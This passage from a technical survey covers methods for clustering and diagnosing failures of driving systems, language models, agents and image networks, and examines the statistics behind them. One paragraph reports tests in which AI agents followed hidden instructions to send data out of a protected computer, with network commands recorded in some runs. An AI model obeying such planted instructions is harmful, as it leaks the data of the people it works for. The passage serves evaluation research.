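| **Automatic sorting** | | |
| Possibly the same root cause | 84 | 72 |
| Different failure | 10 | 15 |
| No failure, or incomplete run | 78 | 87 |
| Invalid or crashed simulation | 8 | 6 |
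| **Manual review** | | |
| Strictly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| Partly preserved | 34 | 27 |
| Not preserved | 81 | 100 |

The method strictly preserved the root cause in 36 percent of the 180 variants, compared with 29 percent for the label alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.104). With partly preserved cases included, the figures were 55 and 44 percent (p = 0.011). This second result is weaker than it looks because the test treats the 180 pairs as independent, although they come from only 30 scenarios. Also, only 94 variants set off any alarm, so at least five of the 99 counted as strictly or partly preserved involved no detected failure.

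Success depended heavily on the original failure. When the failure had set off one type of alarm, 62.5 percent of the variants strictly preserved its root cause, compared with only 6 percent when it had set off three types. The description did not help in scenarios that involved a collision, where 8 of 72 variants succeeded with it and 11 of 72 without it. Cao and colleagues gave a model the earlier results for the nine scenarios that had produced no strict success and let it try again. It succeeded on three of the nine within 60 further variants, but another 72 variants produced no more strict successes.

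All of these figures depend on the two students' judgement, and Cao and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed. Such judgements can differ even between experts. In the truck study, two Volvo engineers who knew the actual fix for each incident judged the three best explanations from an AI system. One accepted at least one explanation in 9 of the 12 cases, and the other did so in only 4. The students had no known fix to refer to. Their "root cause" is also an interaction in the scene, such as a road user in the car's path, and two different defects in Autoware could cause failures in the same interaction.

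### Measuring the variety of failures

When researchers compare test methods for driving systems, they usually pool the failures from all the methods, cluster them and ask how each method's failures are distributed. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use two measures. Coverage is the share of the clusters that a method reaches. Entropy describes how evenly its failures are spread over them:

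H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

where pᵢ is the share of the method's failures that fall in cluster i, and k is the total number of clusters. With four clusters and eight failures, two in each cluster give an entropy of 1. A split of 5, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.77 with the same full coverage, and eight failures in one cluster give 0.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, report both measures for a tool that selects either a fast, crude simulator or a slow, realistic one for each scenario. They compared it with each simulator alone and with a surrogate, a model that predicts the outcome so that some runs can be skipped. They clustered the failures with HDBSCAN, using features such as the smallest distance to another road user and the car's top speed. Each cell gives coverage, then entropy, in percent.

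| Method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude simulator only | 23 / 64 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 31 |
| Realistic simulator only | 60 / 80 | 83 / 32 | 77 / 48 |
| Surrogate | 11 / 91 | 17 / 7 | 55 / 54 |
| SimFusion | 94 / 43 | 100 / 34 | 88 / 58 |

The emergency braking results show that failure counts can be misleading. The surrogate found more failures per run than the realistic simulator (an average of 164 versus 76), but its failures covered fewer of the clusters (11 percent versus 60 percent).

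Sorokin and colleagues conclude that SimFusion finds the most diverse failures overall. It has the highest coverage, but its average entropy is 45 percent, compared with 53 percent for the realistic simulator alone. The entropy figures are also hard to interpret. A method that reaches 2 of 18 clusters has a coverage of 11 percent, and by Biagiola and Tonella's formula its entropy could be at most 24 percent. The surrogate's entropy of 91 percent would be impossible under that formula with any realistic number of clusters. Sorokin and colleagues probably measured evenness only over the clusters that each method reached, in which case a method can score well by dividing its failures equally between two clusters.

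SimFusion's large lead in coverage may come partly from finding more failures. In emergency braking it found 247 per run, about half of the total for all four methods. HDBSCAN could form a cluster there from only three similar failures, and SimFusion discards a scenario only if its settings match those of an earlier one, so near-duplicates could form clusters that no other method reaches. Removing duplicates as Dynasto does, and then sampling the same number of failures from each method, would show how much of the lead remains.

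The choice of what to cluster can matter even more. In Biagiola and Tonella's driving experiment, the method that found the most failures, 42 on average, had an entropy of 98 percent when its failures were clustered by the shape of the track, but 13 percent when they were clustered by the car's path. It had found many different tracks on which the car failed in much the same way. Another method found only 11 failures, but their entropy was 87 percent when clustered by the car's path. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that measuring the variety of scenarios, driving commands or violations separately misses how they are connected.

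Researchers must also choose the number of clusters. *DISEIL* (2026) sorts a robot's failures into three groups but warns that three is not the true number of ways the robot fails. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) clustered the failures of parking, driving and walking systems into every number of groups from 2 to 40 and compared the methods each time. Their own method reached the most clusters at almost every setting, so its lead doesn't depend on knowing how many kinds of failure there are.

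## Grouping failures of language models and agents

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their strongest language models through an interface that accepts and returns text, but they don't release the weights. Other companies that build products on these models, such as in-car assistants, may therefore be unable to see inside them, so testing is usually black-box. Testers can't use neuron coverage or HUDD's heatmaps, which require access to a model's internals. Uncertainty scores such as DeepGini are also hard to apply, because a free-form answer isn't chosen from a fixed set of classes with a probability for each.

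Open-ended answers also make failures harder to recognise. A digit classifier is wrong whenever its output differs from the label, but many differently worded answers to a question can be right. Testers often use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is acceptable, but the judge also makes errors.

Like VGG-16's image features, text embeddings reflect an input's content more than the reason for the failure. Two wrong answers about chemistry will probably lie near each other even if one resulted from an incorrectly recalled fact and the other from an arithmetic mistake.

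### How ProbeLLM finds and groups failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the first problem by using only questions with a definite answer. Its tool, ProbeLLM, starts with questions from an existing benchmark and uses GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to write new ones. GPT-5.2 can run Python code and search the web to work out a reference answer, and it also acts as the judge. Each new question costs less than ten cents on average.

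ProbeLLM generates questions in two ways. Macro search asks for a topic unlike those already covered, and shows GPT-5.2 a typical question from each group of earlier ones to steer it away from them. Micro search makes a small change to one earlier question, such as replacing a name. To decide which question to build on, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which each question is a node and the questions derived from it are its branches. The score of a question v that branches from u is

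score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

where N counts the new questions tried from a node so far, E counts how many of them the model failed, and β is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose β is 1 and u has led to 40 new questions. One of its branches has led to 10 new questions and 6 failures, so it scores 0.6 + 0.61 = 1.21. Another has led to 2 questions and 1 failure, and scores 0.5 + 1.36 = 1.86. ProbeLLM builds on the second one next, despite its lower failure rate, because it has hardly explored there. The same rule chooses between macro and micro search.

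ProbeLLM uses GPT-5.2 to compare each wrong answer with the reference answer and describe the error. It then embeds each question together with its error description, because embedding the questions alone would mostly group the failures by subject. HDBSCAN clusters these embeddings.

ProbeLLM then tries to describe the limits of each weakness. It takes a few failures from the centre of the cluster and a few from its edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. A language model uses these examples to write a short description of the weakness. In a hypothetical cluster of errors in counting days, an edge failure might be a question about the number of days from 27 February to 2 March 2028, paired with a correctly answered question about the same dates in 2027. The pair suggests that the tested model has trouble with leap years, whereas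 the failures alone might suggest trouble with dates in general.

This restores some of the information that testers lose by clustering only failures. But the nearest success may not be very near, especially for a weak model. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 90 percent of the 100 programming questions, which left only about ten correct answers on that subject for comparison. The description is also a guess. Writing new questions that fit it and checking whether the model fails on them would test it with fairly little effort, but the procedure does not include this step.

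### What the clusters contain

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. The average error rate ranged from 37 percent for GPT-oss-20b to 80 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search concentrates on the kinds of question that have already caused failures. The researchers also clustered the failures of four of the models on the original benchmarks.

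| Model | Error rate with ProbeLLM | ProbeLLM clusters | Average size | Benchmark clusters | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 10 | 10.8 | 4 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 11 | 13.6 | 2 | 114 |
| Ministral | 65% | 18 | 10.6 | 6 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 19 | 12.6 | 4 | 60.3 |

Across the 12 models, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.864 with the error rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of clusters is a meaningful measure of how varied a model's failures are. But the table suggests that the correlation arises because ProbeLLM's clusters are all roughly the same size, so a model with more failures will have more clusters whether or not its failures are more varied.

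The search may also create some of the clusters. Micro search produces many slight variations of a question, and a density-based algorithm readily groups them. That could explain why ProbeLLM's clusters are smaller and more numerous than those from the benchmarks, which contain few near-copies.

For the five models with published figures, HDBSCAN left between 32 and 51 percent of failures as noise, meaning that it assigned them to no cluster. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' image experiments, the share was 3 to 9 percent of test-set failures. Two earlier search methods did worse than ProbeLLM on Llama-3.1-8B, with 61 and 77 percent of failures left as noise compared with 37 percent. Even with ProbeLLM, half of the failures of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were left unclustered and so contributed to no description of a weakness.

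The groupings also depend on the clustering settings. Huang and colleagues ran HDBSCAN with 25 combinations of settings and examined pairs of failures that shared a cluster in at least one of them. On average, such a pair shared a cluster in 55 to 82 percent of the combinations, depending on the model. The researchers call this robust, but 55 percent seems low for that description. Which model writes the questions may also matter. GPT-5.2 had 10 clusters when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions, but 5 in a separate comparison of model generations.

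To check whether the clusters make sense to people, Huang and colleagues showed five annotators sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another. The annotators picked out the failure from the other cluster 93 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The clusters are clearly coherent, but the annotators could have identified the odd one out by its subject alone. For example, one of the clusters highlighted for GPT-5.2 concerns hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. Wrong answers on that topic could come from one missing piece of knowledge or from several unrelated mistakes on hard questions. The test would be much more informative if the odd one out came from the same subject but involved a different kind of error.

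### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

If similar text is a poor sign of a shared cause, a tester might group tasks by which models fail them instead. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) describes each task by a row of 18 results, showing whether each of 18 models passed or failed. Two tasks on different subjects are close together if the same models fail both.

Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and kept the 1,253 on which at least one of four recent models failed. Each task gets a combined vector:

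z = [α × text embedding, (1 − α) × pass/fail pattern]

Saban chose α = 0.1, which gives a difference in the pattern nine times the weight of an equal difference in the text. UMAP then reduces the number of dimensions in the vectors, and HDBSCAN clusters them. The table shows the results for four of the six values of α that Saban tried.

| Weight on text (α) | Silhouette | Clusters | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
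| 0 (pattern only) | 0.21 | 16 | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 25 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14 | 23.7% |
| 1 (text only) | 0.09 | 15 | 45.2% |

Saban concludes that the pattern of which models fail a task carries more signal than the task's text. The pattern does produce a higher silhouette score and less noise, but the scores aren't directly comparable because each is computed from distances in a different space. Short rows of passes and failures are also easier to group than long text embeddings because many of the rows are identical.

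Text also contributes more to the 25 clusters than its small weight suggests. All four recent models failed on 836 of the 1,253 tasks. For most tasks, the other models' results add little information, because 12 of the 18 models come from an archive that lacks results for more than four-fifths of the tasks, and Saban filled these gaps with each model's average. When two tasks have the same pattern of results, only the text can separate them. This may be why astronomy, anatomy, abstract algebra and business ethics have separate clusters, although the recent models failed on 89 to 97 percent of the tasks in each.

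The count of 25 clusters is also unstable. A rerun produced 23, and other ways of filling the gaps produced between 10 and 14, with silhouette scores from 0.56 to 0.78.

To show that a silhouette of 0.119 is more than chance, Saban ran a permutation test on the 23-cluster version, which scored 0.140. The test keeps every task's cluster label but shuffles each model's results among the tasks. This preserves each model's pass rate but removes the tendency of models to fail the same tasks. In 1,000 shuffles, the average score was −0.085, and none reached 0.140.

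This evidence is weaker than it looks because HDBSCAN had fitted the labels to the real results, so they were bound to suit those results better than shuffled ones. Clustering each shuffled dataset afresh would be a fairer comparison, but Saban avoided it because of the computation required.

### Common cause or common difficulty

Even a fairer permutation test couldn't show that tasks in one cluster share a cause, because shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. Suppose a strong, a middling and a weak model attempt tasks that differ only in difficulty. All three pass the easiest tasks, the weak model fails the next group, the weak and middling models fail the one after that, and all three fail the hardest. Clustering the tasks by which models fail them would return four perfectly separated groups that differ only in difficulty.

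Saban's second dataset comes close to this. It contains 363 conversations with up to six earlier turns, tested on five models, and HDBSCAN formed six clusters with a silhouette of 0.92. The largest cluster contains 162 conversations, mostly the longest, that every model failed, and another contains 42 that every model passed. These two clusters make up about three-quarters of the clustered conversations, and their identical rows push the silhouette towards 1. A tester can infer that long conversations are hard, but not that the five models fail for the same reason.

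A better baseline would be simulated results that depend only on each task's difficulty and each model's ability. Clusters that also appear in the simulation need no further explanation. Clusters where a strong model fails and a weaker one succeeds would be the interesting ones, since difficulty alone can't easily produce them.

FailureScope has such a cluster. GPT-5.4 failed 96 percent of the time on a group of business questions, while the much older Llama-3 70B failed only 7 percent of the time. The most likely cause is the scoring. All four recent models failed on 356 (71 percent) of the 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. If each had guessed at random among four options, all four would have been wrong on only about 32 percent (0.75⁴). They also all failed on 453 of 500 short programming tasks. Saban scored these models with automatic checkers but took the results for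 Llama-3 from the archive, so a checker that often misread correct answers would explain the difference. Hundreds of tasks would then share a cause in the test software.

Clusters can be useful for prediction even if their failures don't share a cause. Saban left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the others, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters by how badly the omitted model did on them. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, the ranking ordered about 90 percent of cluster pairs correctly, compared with 67 percent for 50 random tasks. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the original benchmarks worked about as well as spreading them over the clusters. If the checkers were at fault, however, the sample partly predicts which answers they misread.

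### Failures of an in-car assistant

A product built on a language model can fail in more ways than the model alone. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested a BMW assistant that recommends places to drive to. A request such as "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4" goes through a language model and a live search for venues before the driver gets an answer.

STELLAR, the test tool, describes each request by features such as the type of venue, politeness, slang and misheard words. A genetic algorithm recombines the features of requests that came closest to failure, and another language model turns them into sentences. The researchers pooled the failures from STELLAR and two simpler methods, clustered embeddings of the assistant's answers with K-means, read 100 failures from each cluster and named the type of failure they saw. They arrived at nine types:

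- the call to the system fails, the answer is empty, or the assistant repeats the request without searching
- the venue has the wrong rating, or the assistant can't find a venue that exists
- a distorted word makes the assistant misread a name or switch language
- the assistant misunderstands the purpose of the request, or shows the driver technical text such as a filter setting

An expert with seven years of experience in testing such systems reviewed the nine failure types and considered all of them realistic and most of them severe. Testers had often seen six of the types before and had seen the language switch in another form, but the misread names and the technical text were new to them. The review is good evidence that the groups are useful in practice but weak evidence that they correspond to faults, because one person reviewed categories that the researchers had already named, and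 nobody traced the failures back through the software.

Clustering answers also groups failures by symptom. "I could not find ae supermarket" and a German reply saying that nothing suitable was found belong to different types, although a distorted word triggered both. Conversely, the assistant could give the same apology after a misheard word and after a broken search. Clustering the requests as well would help separate those cases.

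The same team did this in a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers kept the systems from the first study, which also included an open-source navigation assistant and a set of language models tested with dangerous requests. They added an assistant that controls windows, lights and heating, in a BMW version and an open-source one. They embedded each failing request together with the answer, used hierarchical clustering, and chose the number of clusters by the silhouette score. Before counting the clusters each method reached, they drew equally large samples of failures from each one, so that no method could lead merely by finding more failures. The SimFusion comparison of driving tests had this problem.

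Like DeepJanus, the new version of the tool rewards distance from earlier failures and regularly replaces some candidates, here with requests far from those failures. On average, its samples reached 78 percent of the clusters, compared with 72 percent for the original STELLAR and 78 percent for random requests. The new version therefore only matched random requests in variety, although it usually found more failures in the same time. On the BMW navigation assistant, for example, it found 147 on average, compared with about 125 for random requests and 196 for the original STELLAR. Nearly every method reached over 90 percent of the clusters on the two BMW systems, probably because there were few to reach, so those coverage figures are not very informative.

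### Errors of the judge

Both in-car studies rely on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge the wording of the answers. Its agreement with people, measured by the F1 score, was 0.79 for dangerous requests and 0.71 for navigation. F1 combines the share of flagged failures that are real with the share of real failures that are flagged. For example, a judge that flags 100 failures, of which 71 are real, and misses another 29 has an F1 of 0.71. At that error rate, a sizeable part of every collection of failures may be acceptable answers.

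Human raters don't always agree either. Ten BMW participants rated 30 navigation answers, and their agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.62 on whether an answer was relevant, 0.69 on whether it offered a next step and only 0.43 on whether it was direct enough. The test combines these three ratings with weights of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30, and counts a score below 0.75 as a failure. If the three levels of each rating count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a fully relevant but slightly wordy answer that offers no next step scores 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.70 and fails. It then enters the clustering alongside answers that send the driver to the wrong restaurant. For the assistant that controls windows and lights, the judge rated only relevance and clarity, and its F1 rose to 0.96, although on a small set of examples.

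A reference answer makes judging easier but can be wrong. In ProbeLLM's human evaluation, annotators agreed with every sampled decision by the judge, but considered only about 94 percent of the reference answers correct. If a model fails on 37 percent of the questions and 6 percent of all questions have a wrong reference, the wrong references could account for up to a sixth of its failures. The search may even favor questions with wrong references. If GPT-5.2's reference answers tend to be wrong for a certain kind of question, ProbeLLM will count correct answers as failures and generate more questions of that kind.

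Error rates depended on which model wrote the questions, which is somewhat concerning. All four models tested with both question writers had higher error rates on questions from Llama-3.3-70B than on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2, for example, had an error rate of 46 percent on Llama's questions and 32 percent on Claude's. Llama's questions may have exposed more weaknesses, but Llama is the weaker model and probably also wrote more faulty questions.

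Random errors by a judge would mostly be scattered among the clusters or end up as noise. Systematic errors are more misleading because they resemble one another and can form a cluster. Saban found an example in tests of whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, would follow hidden instructions to send data out of a protected computer. For one type of attack, the judge marked 73 to 100 percent of runs as successful, depending on the model, but the computer recorded no network command in any of the 210 runs. The agents had only described the malicious script or written it as pseudocode. When Saban grouped the nine combinations of attack and model by the judge's success rate and the recorded one, the three combinations involving this attack formed a separate group.

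The judge also missed successful attacks. For another type of attack, it reported no successes in 30 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the computer had recorded network commands in 30 percent of them. When an action leaves a record, testers should use the record to identify failures and use the judge only for what must be assessed by reading.

### Where an agent's run goes wrong

An agent's final answer often reveals little about its mistake. In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that research a question by dividing it into subquestions, searching the web repeatedly and combining what they find. They collected 1,932 runs of three such systems and randomly sampled 384 with wrong answers. They read the transcripts and classified each run by the earliest error that the agent never corrected, rather than clustering the runs.

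| Stage | What goes wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Subquestions (65.6%) | misreads ambiguous wording | 18.8% |
| | drops a necessary detail | 18.5% |
| | overlooks a clue in the question | 17.4% |
| | can't identify something described indirectly | 10.9% |
| Web search (24.2%) | can't read a relevant page | 11.2% |
| | chooses search terms that lead elsewhere | 5.7% |
| | follows a more popular topic | 4.7% |
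| | changes the meaning in translation | 2.6% |
| Final reasoning (10.2%) | gets a simple operation wrong | 10.2% |

In one run, the agent needed the period in which the film *American Pie 4* is set, but shortened its search to "American Pie 4 story time", which could just as easily return the release date. In another, it found the years of John Lennon's birth and death, but added their digits instead of the years themselves. An embedding of these transcripts would probably place both near other questions about entertainment, which is a good reason to group them by the kind of error. Grouping them this way requires a lot of reading and access to the intermediate steps, which a company selling a finished agent may not reveal.

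The categories also depend on judgement. Two researchers categorised the first 100 runs together and then split the other 284, so only one person categorised each of those. Misreading a clue, dropping it and overlooking it are easy to confuse, and those three categories cover more than half of the failures.

Li and colleagues ignore errors that the agent corrects, which is the more lenient of the two rules that robotics researchers use. The rule is still biased towards early stages. If an agent misreads the question and would also have added the numbers wrongly, only the misreading counts, so better subquestions wouldn't necessarily fix 65.6 percent of the runs. Li and colleagues describe the shares as observed origins of failure and don't claim that each error was necessary for the wrong answer.

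They then used the categories to design a test tool, also called EMBERS, which rewrites questions that an agent normally answers correctly, for example by replacing a name with an indirect description. The tool can't determine whether two new failures have the same cause, so it treats them as different if they come from different original questions or different kinds of rewriting. This is reasonable for keeping a search varied, but it would be a poor way to count faults. An agent that can't handle indirect descriptions might fail on 20 questions for that one reason, and the tool would treat them as 20 different failures.

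Correcting the suspected error and letting the agent continue from there would be a more direct test of the cause. One such rerun wouldn't be enough, because an agent's results vary between runs even when nothing changes. WebSailor, one of the three systems, answered 18 percent of the questions in one benchmark correctly in a single run, but only 6 percent correctly in all three of its runs. A tester would therefore have to repeat the run several times with the correction and several times without it, and compare how often the agent succeeds.

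## Using failure clusters to explain and repair a model

An engineer with a folder of misclassified faces has to decide what to change. A cluster is useful if it helps the engineer find a repair that works, even if it doesn't correspond to exactly one fault.

### Inspecting a few images

The engineer usually starts by looking at a few images from each cluster. Attaoui and colleagues did this with SAFE's clusters for the head-position network. In one cluster, the head is turned so far that one eye is out of sight, and the researchers suggest that the hidden eye confuses the network. In a second cluster, the other eye is hidden. Two more show heads in positions close to the border between two classes, which were missing from the training images.

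SAFE found only that the images in each cluster have similar features. The hidden eye is the researchers' interpretation, and they acknowledge that SAFE can't determine the underlying cause. A head turned that far also shows less of the mouth and casts different shadows, either of which could mislead the network. A simulator could help test the interpretation by generating forward-facing heads with one eye covered. If the network still gets those images right, a hidden eye alone isn't enough to cause the failure.

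Inspection can also miss a cause that all the failures share. For HUDD, Fahmy and colleagues trained the head-position network on six simulated faces and tested it on a seventh. The network got 94 percent of the training images right but only 44 percent of the test images. The unfamiliar face is an obvious possible cause, but it appears in every test image, so it doesn't distinguish one cluster from another.

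The right repair depends on the diagnosis. HUDD's clusters for the gaze and head-position networks include these:

| What the images share | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze close to the border between two classes | too few such training images | add images and retrain |
| White teeth showing | no teeth visible in the training images | add images and retrain |
| Eyes looking straight ahead | no class for this direction | add a class |
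| Face in an unlikely position | poor control over the simulator | improve the simulator |

Retraining on more images of eyes that look straight ahead would be useless without the new class, because none of the eight existing labels is correct for them. Attaoui and colleagues therefore advise engineers to look for such problems before retraining, and to change the network's design only if retraining doesn't help enough.

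### How much inspection clusters save

To find out how many images an engineer needs to see, Attaoui and colleagues gave 19 doctoral students random samples from SAFE's clusters and asked what the images had in common. Of the 19 answers, 17 were correct with five images, 16 with ten, and 14 with fifteen. The differences are not significant, but extra images didn't help much, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to include an image that doesn't fit.

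The students chose their answers from a list of descriptions, such as "The eyes are abnormally open". An engineer has no such list, so the real task is harder. The experiment also tested only whether people recognise a shared feature, not whether that feature caused the failures.

An engineer who looked at five images per cluster with SAFE would see between 1 and 26 percent of the failing images, depending on the system. This probably saves time, but it's unclear how much, because comparing images and settling on a description takes longer than glancing at each one. Attaoui and colleagues didn't time the students, and Fahmy and colleagues left a user study of time savings with HUDD to future work. SAFE needs at most 3.5 minutes of computing time to form the clusters and select images for retraining, while HUDD can take 65 minutes.

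### Turning a cluster into a rule

A description such as "head turned a long way" is too vague for a safety engineer who has to estimate how often the condition will occur on the road. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, introduced SEDE, a tool that describes the condition as limits on a simulator's settings. It starts with failures on real photographs, which have no simulator settings, so it first has to find simulated images that resemble them:

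1. HUDD groups the failing photographs into clusters.
2. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm varies the simulator's settings to produce a varied set of images that belong to the cluster. A second search looks for similar images on which the network fails, and a third for images close to those failures that the network gets right.
3. PART, a program that learns rules, finds conditions on the settings that separate the failures from the correct images.
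4. The simulator generates more images that meet these conditions, and the engineer retrains the network on them.

SEDE decides whether a simulated image *i* belongs to a cluster by comparing heatmaps:

distance(i) = d(i, m) / r

SEDE compares an image's heatmap with that of the cluster's most central image. The image belongs to the cluster if the difference is no greater than it is for the member farthest from the central image. Because SEDE relies on these heatmaps, it is not a black-box method, and neither is HUDD.

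One published example for head position has five rules. PART applies them in order and uses the first one that fits:

1. If the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees, the network fails.
2. If it is turned by less than 13.34 degrees, the network is correct.
3. If it is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30, the network fails.
4. If it is tilted by 60 degrees or less, the network is correct.
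5. Otherwise, the network fails.

For a head turned by 40 degrees, the rules predict a failure if it is also tilted by 65 degrees, and a correct answer if it is upright.

PART leaves out any setting that has the same range in the failures and the correct images. If all the images show someone looking up, for example, the rules omit this. SEDE therefore adds the range of each missing setting, such as a head raised by more than 10 degrees. These added limits describe the cluster but don't separate failures from successes, so only PART's conditions are evidence about the cause.

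Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-position networks and one that locates points on a face, such as the corners of the mouth. SEDE produced no rules for 5 of the 31 clusters because the searches found no suitable images. For one of those clusters, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. For each of the other 26 clusters, the researchers generated 500 new images that met the conditions in its rules. The network was less accurate on these images than on random simulated images for all 26 clusters, and the difference was significant for 25.

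The rules vary greatly in how well they predict failure. One of the head-position networks got 87 percent of random simulated images right, but on images that fit each of its seven sets of rules, its accuracy ranged from 6 to 80 percent. The test also used only simulated images. The network that locates facial points was right on 80 percent of real photographs but only 43 percent of random simulated images, so its rules may partly describe flaws in the simulator.

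### Slice discovery

Machine learning researchers study a similar problem called slice discovery. A slice is a coherent part of the data, such as photographs of stop signs in snow, on which a model performs worse than it does overall. Unlike a failure cluster, a slice can include inputs that the model handled correctly, so a tester can calculate the model's error rate on it.

Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) also names the slices. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), Domino groups images by the model's errors and by their features from CLIP, which CAFD uses to link images to words. Domino then finds text that matches each group.

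CLIP's descriptions aren't based on how the model under test works, so CLIP may describe a group as snowy even if the real problem was glare. *CB-SLICE* makes this criticism of methods that rely on a separate model for their explanations. It instead looks for slices among the concepts that the tested model uses to make its predictions. This ties the explanation more closely to the model, but it requires access to the model's internals and works only for concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name and then derive the class from them.

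Many newer methods reverse Domino's order. They first tag the images, often with a language model that can process pictures, and then group them by tag. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that these methods still depend on a fixed dataset, which may contain few examples of some combinations and make it hard to isolate the cause of a failure. If nearly all the snowy photographs were taken at night, for example, the tester can't tell whether snow or darkness caused the failures. FailureAtlas avoids this limit by testing image generators, for which it can write any prompt it needs.

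*GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose failure patterns and a vision-language model to look for them in specific image regions. This suits object detectors, which may miss one object in an image but find all the others. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) makes the search part of model development. A stronger model repeatedly tests a small one and keeps a catalogue of its weaknesses, each with a severity score and the questions that expose it. The developers started the catalogue with failures they expected. Over several rounds, the process rewrote all of these entries and added types of failure they had not listed, such as refusals and nonsensical arithmetic. Such a catalogue helps with repair because developers can ask the same questions again after retraining.

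### Checking whether the description is right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices help people describe a model's weaknesses correctly. They showed 15 participants groups of images from an object detection model and asked them to describe where the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino or from PlaneSpot, a similar tool, and others were random samples of the model's errors. For each of the 180 descriptions, the researchers collected up to 40 images that matched it and calculated

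gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the matching images

A description counts as correct if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.2. If the model detects 70 percent of all stop signs but only 33 percent of those in snow, the gap is 0.37, so "stop signs in snow" would count as correct.

Participants described the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot correctly more often than they did the random errors, which is good evidence that grouping helps. But the number of images in a group that matched a description didn't predict whether the description was correct. For example, 18 of 20 missed stop signs might be in snow because most of the photographs were taken in winter. Participants also often described the same group differently. An engineer should therefore check a description on new images before repairing the model, even if the cluster looks uniform.

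### Choosing images for retraining

HUDD and SAFE also use clusters to choose which new images to label. The engineer collects a large pool of unlabelled images, and the tool assigns them to the failure clusters and selects those closest to known failures. The number selected is about

N = s × T × (1 − a)

where T is the number of test images, a is the network's accuracy on them, and s is a setting that both studies fixed at 0.3. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 80 percent, N is 60. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters have the same size, so that rare causes get as much weight as common ones. The engineer adds the selected images to the original training set and continues training the network.

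The table compares the resulting accuracies with those from labelling randomly chosen images.

| System | Before | Random choice | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial points | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
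| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

These networks are small and old by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Randomly chosen images produced most of the largest gains. For head position, random choice gained 22 points and SAFE gained about 26. The new images for the head-position and facial-point networks included two more simulated faces, which probably helped a lot because the networks had trained on only six. SAFE beat random choice on every system, by 0.5 to 5.3 points, and HUDD beat it by 0.3 to 2.1. The clusters therefore seem to help modestly with choosing images.

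SEDE generates its retraining images instead of selecting them. Retraining with them raised accuracy on real photographs from 80 to 86 percent for the facial-point network, and from 52 to 56 percent and from 51 to 70 percent for the two head-position networks. Adding simulated images chosen either at random or by HUDD lowered accuracy on the first two networks, though HUDD's drop on the facial-point network was only 0.1 percentage points.

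SEDE's gains are probably somewhat inflated. With each method, the researchers retrained a network three times and kept the version that did best on the test photographs, so those photographs were no longer an independent test. The test photographs for head position also all show the same person, so the 19-point gain there might not carry over to other drivers.

### Repairs that break something else

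A rise in overall accuracy can hide new failures. SAFE raised gaze-direction accuracy from 95.95 to 96.74 percent on 132,630 test images, a net gain of about 1,050 correct answers. The retraining might have corrected 1,050 errors and introduced none, or corrected 3,050 and introduced 2,000. The second result could be dangerous if many of the new errors were on images of drivers looking in the same direction. To find new errors, an engineer has to compare the old and new answers image by image, including images outside the cluster that prompted the repair.

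HUDD and SAFE keep the original training set to protect behaviour that was already correct. Zhang and colleagues tested whether keeping it improves accuracy. They retrained steering networks and malware detectors on 50 to 200 selected inputs, alone or with the original training data, and measured the change in accuracy on the remaining test inputs. For steering, accuracy means one minus the root-mean-square error. They selected the inputs with measures such as DeepGini and neuron coverage, not clusters, so the results apply only indirectly to repairs based on clusters.

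| Tests | Selected inputs alone | With original training data |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, all eight tests | +1.7 points | +3.7 points |
| Steering, without the adversarial test | +0.8 points | +0.3 points |
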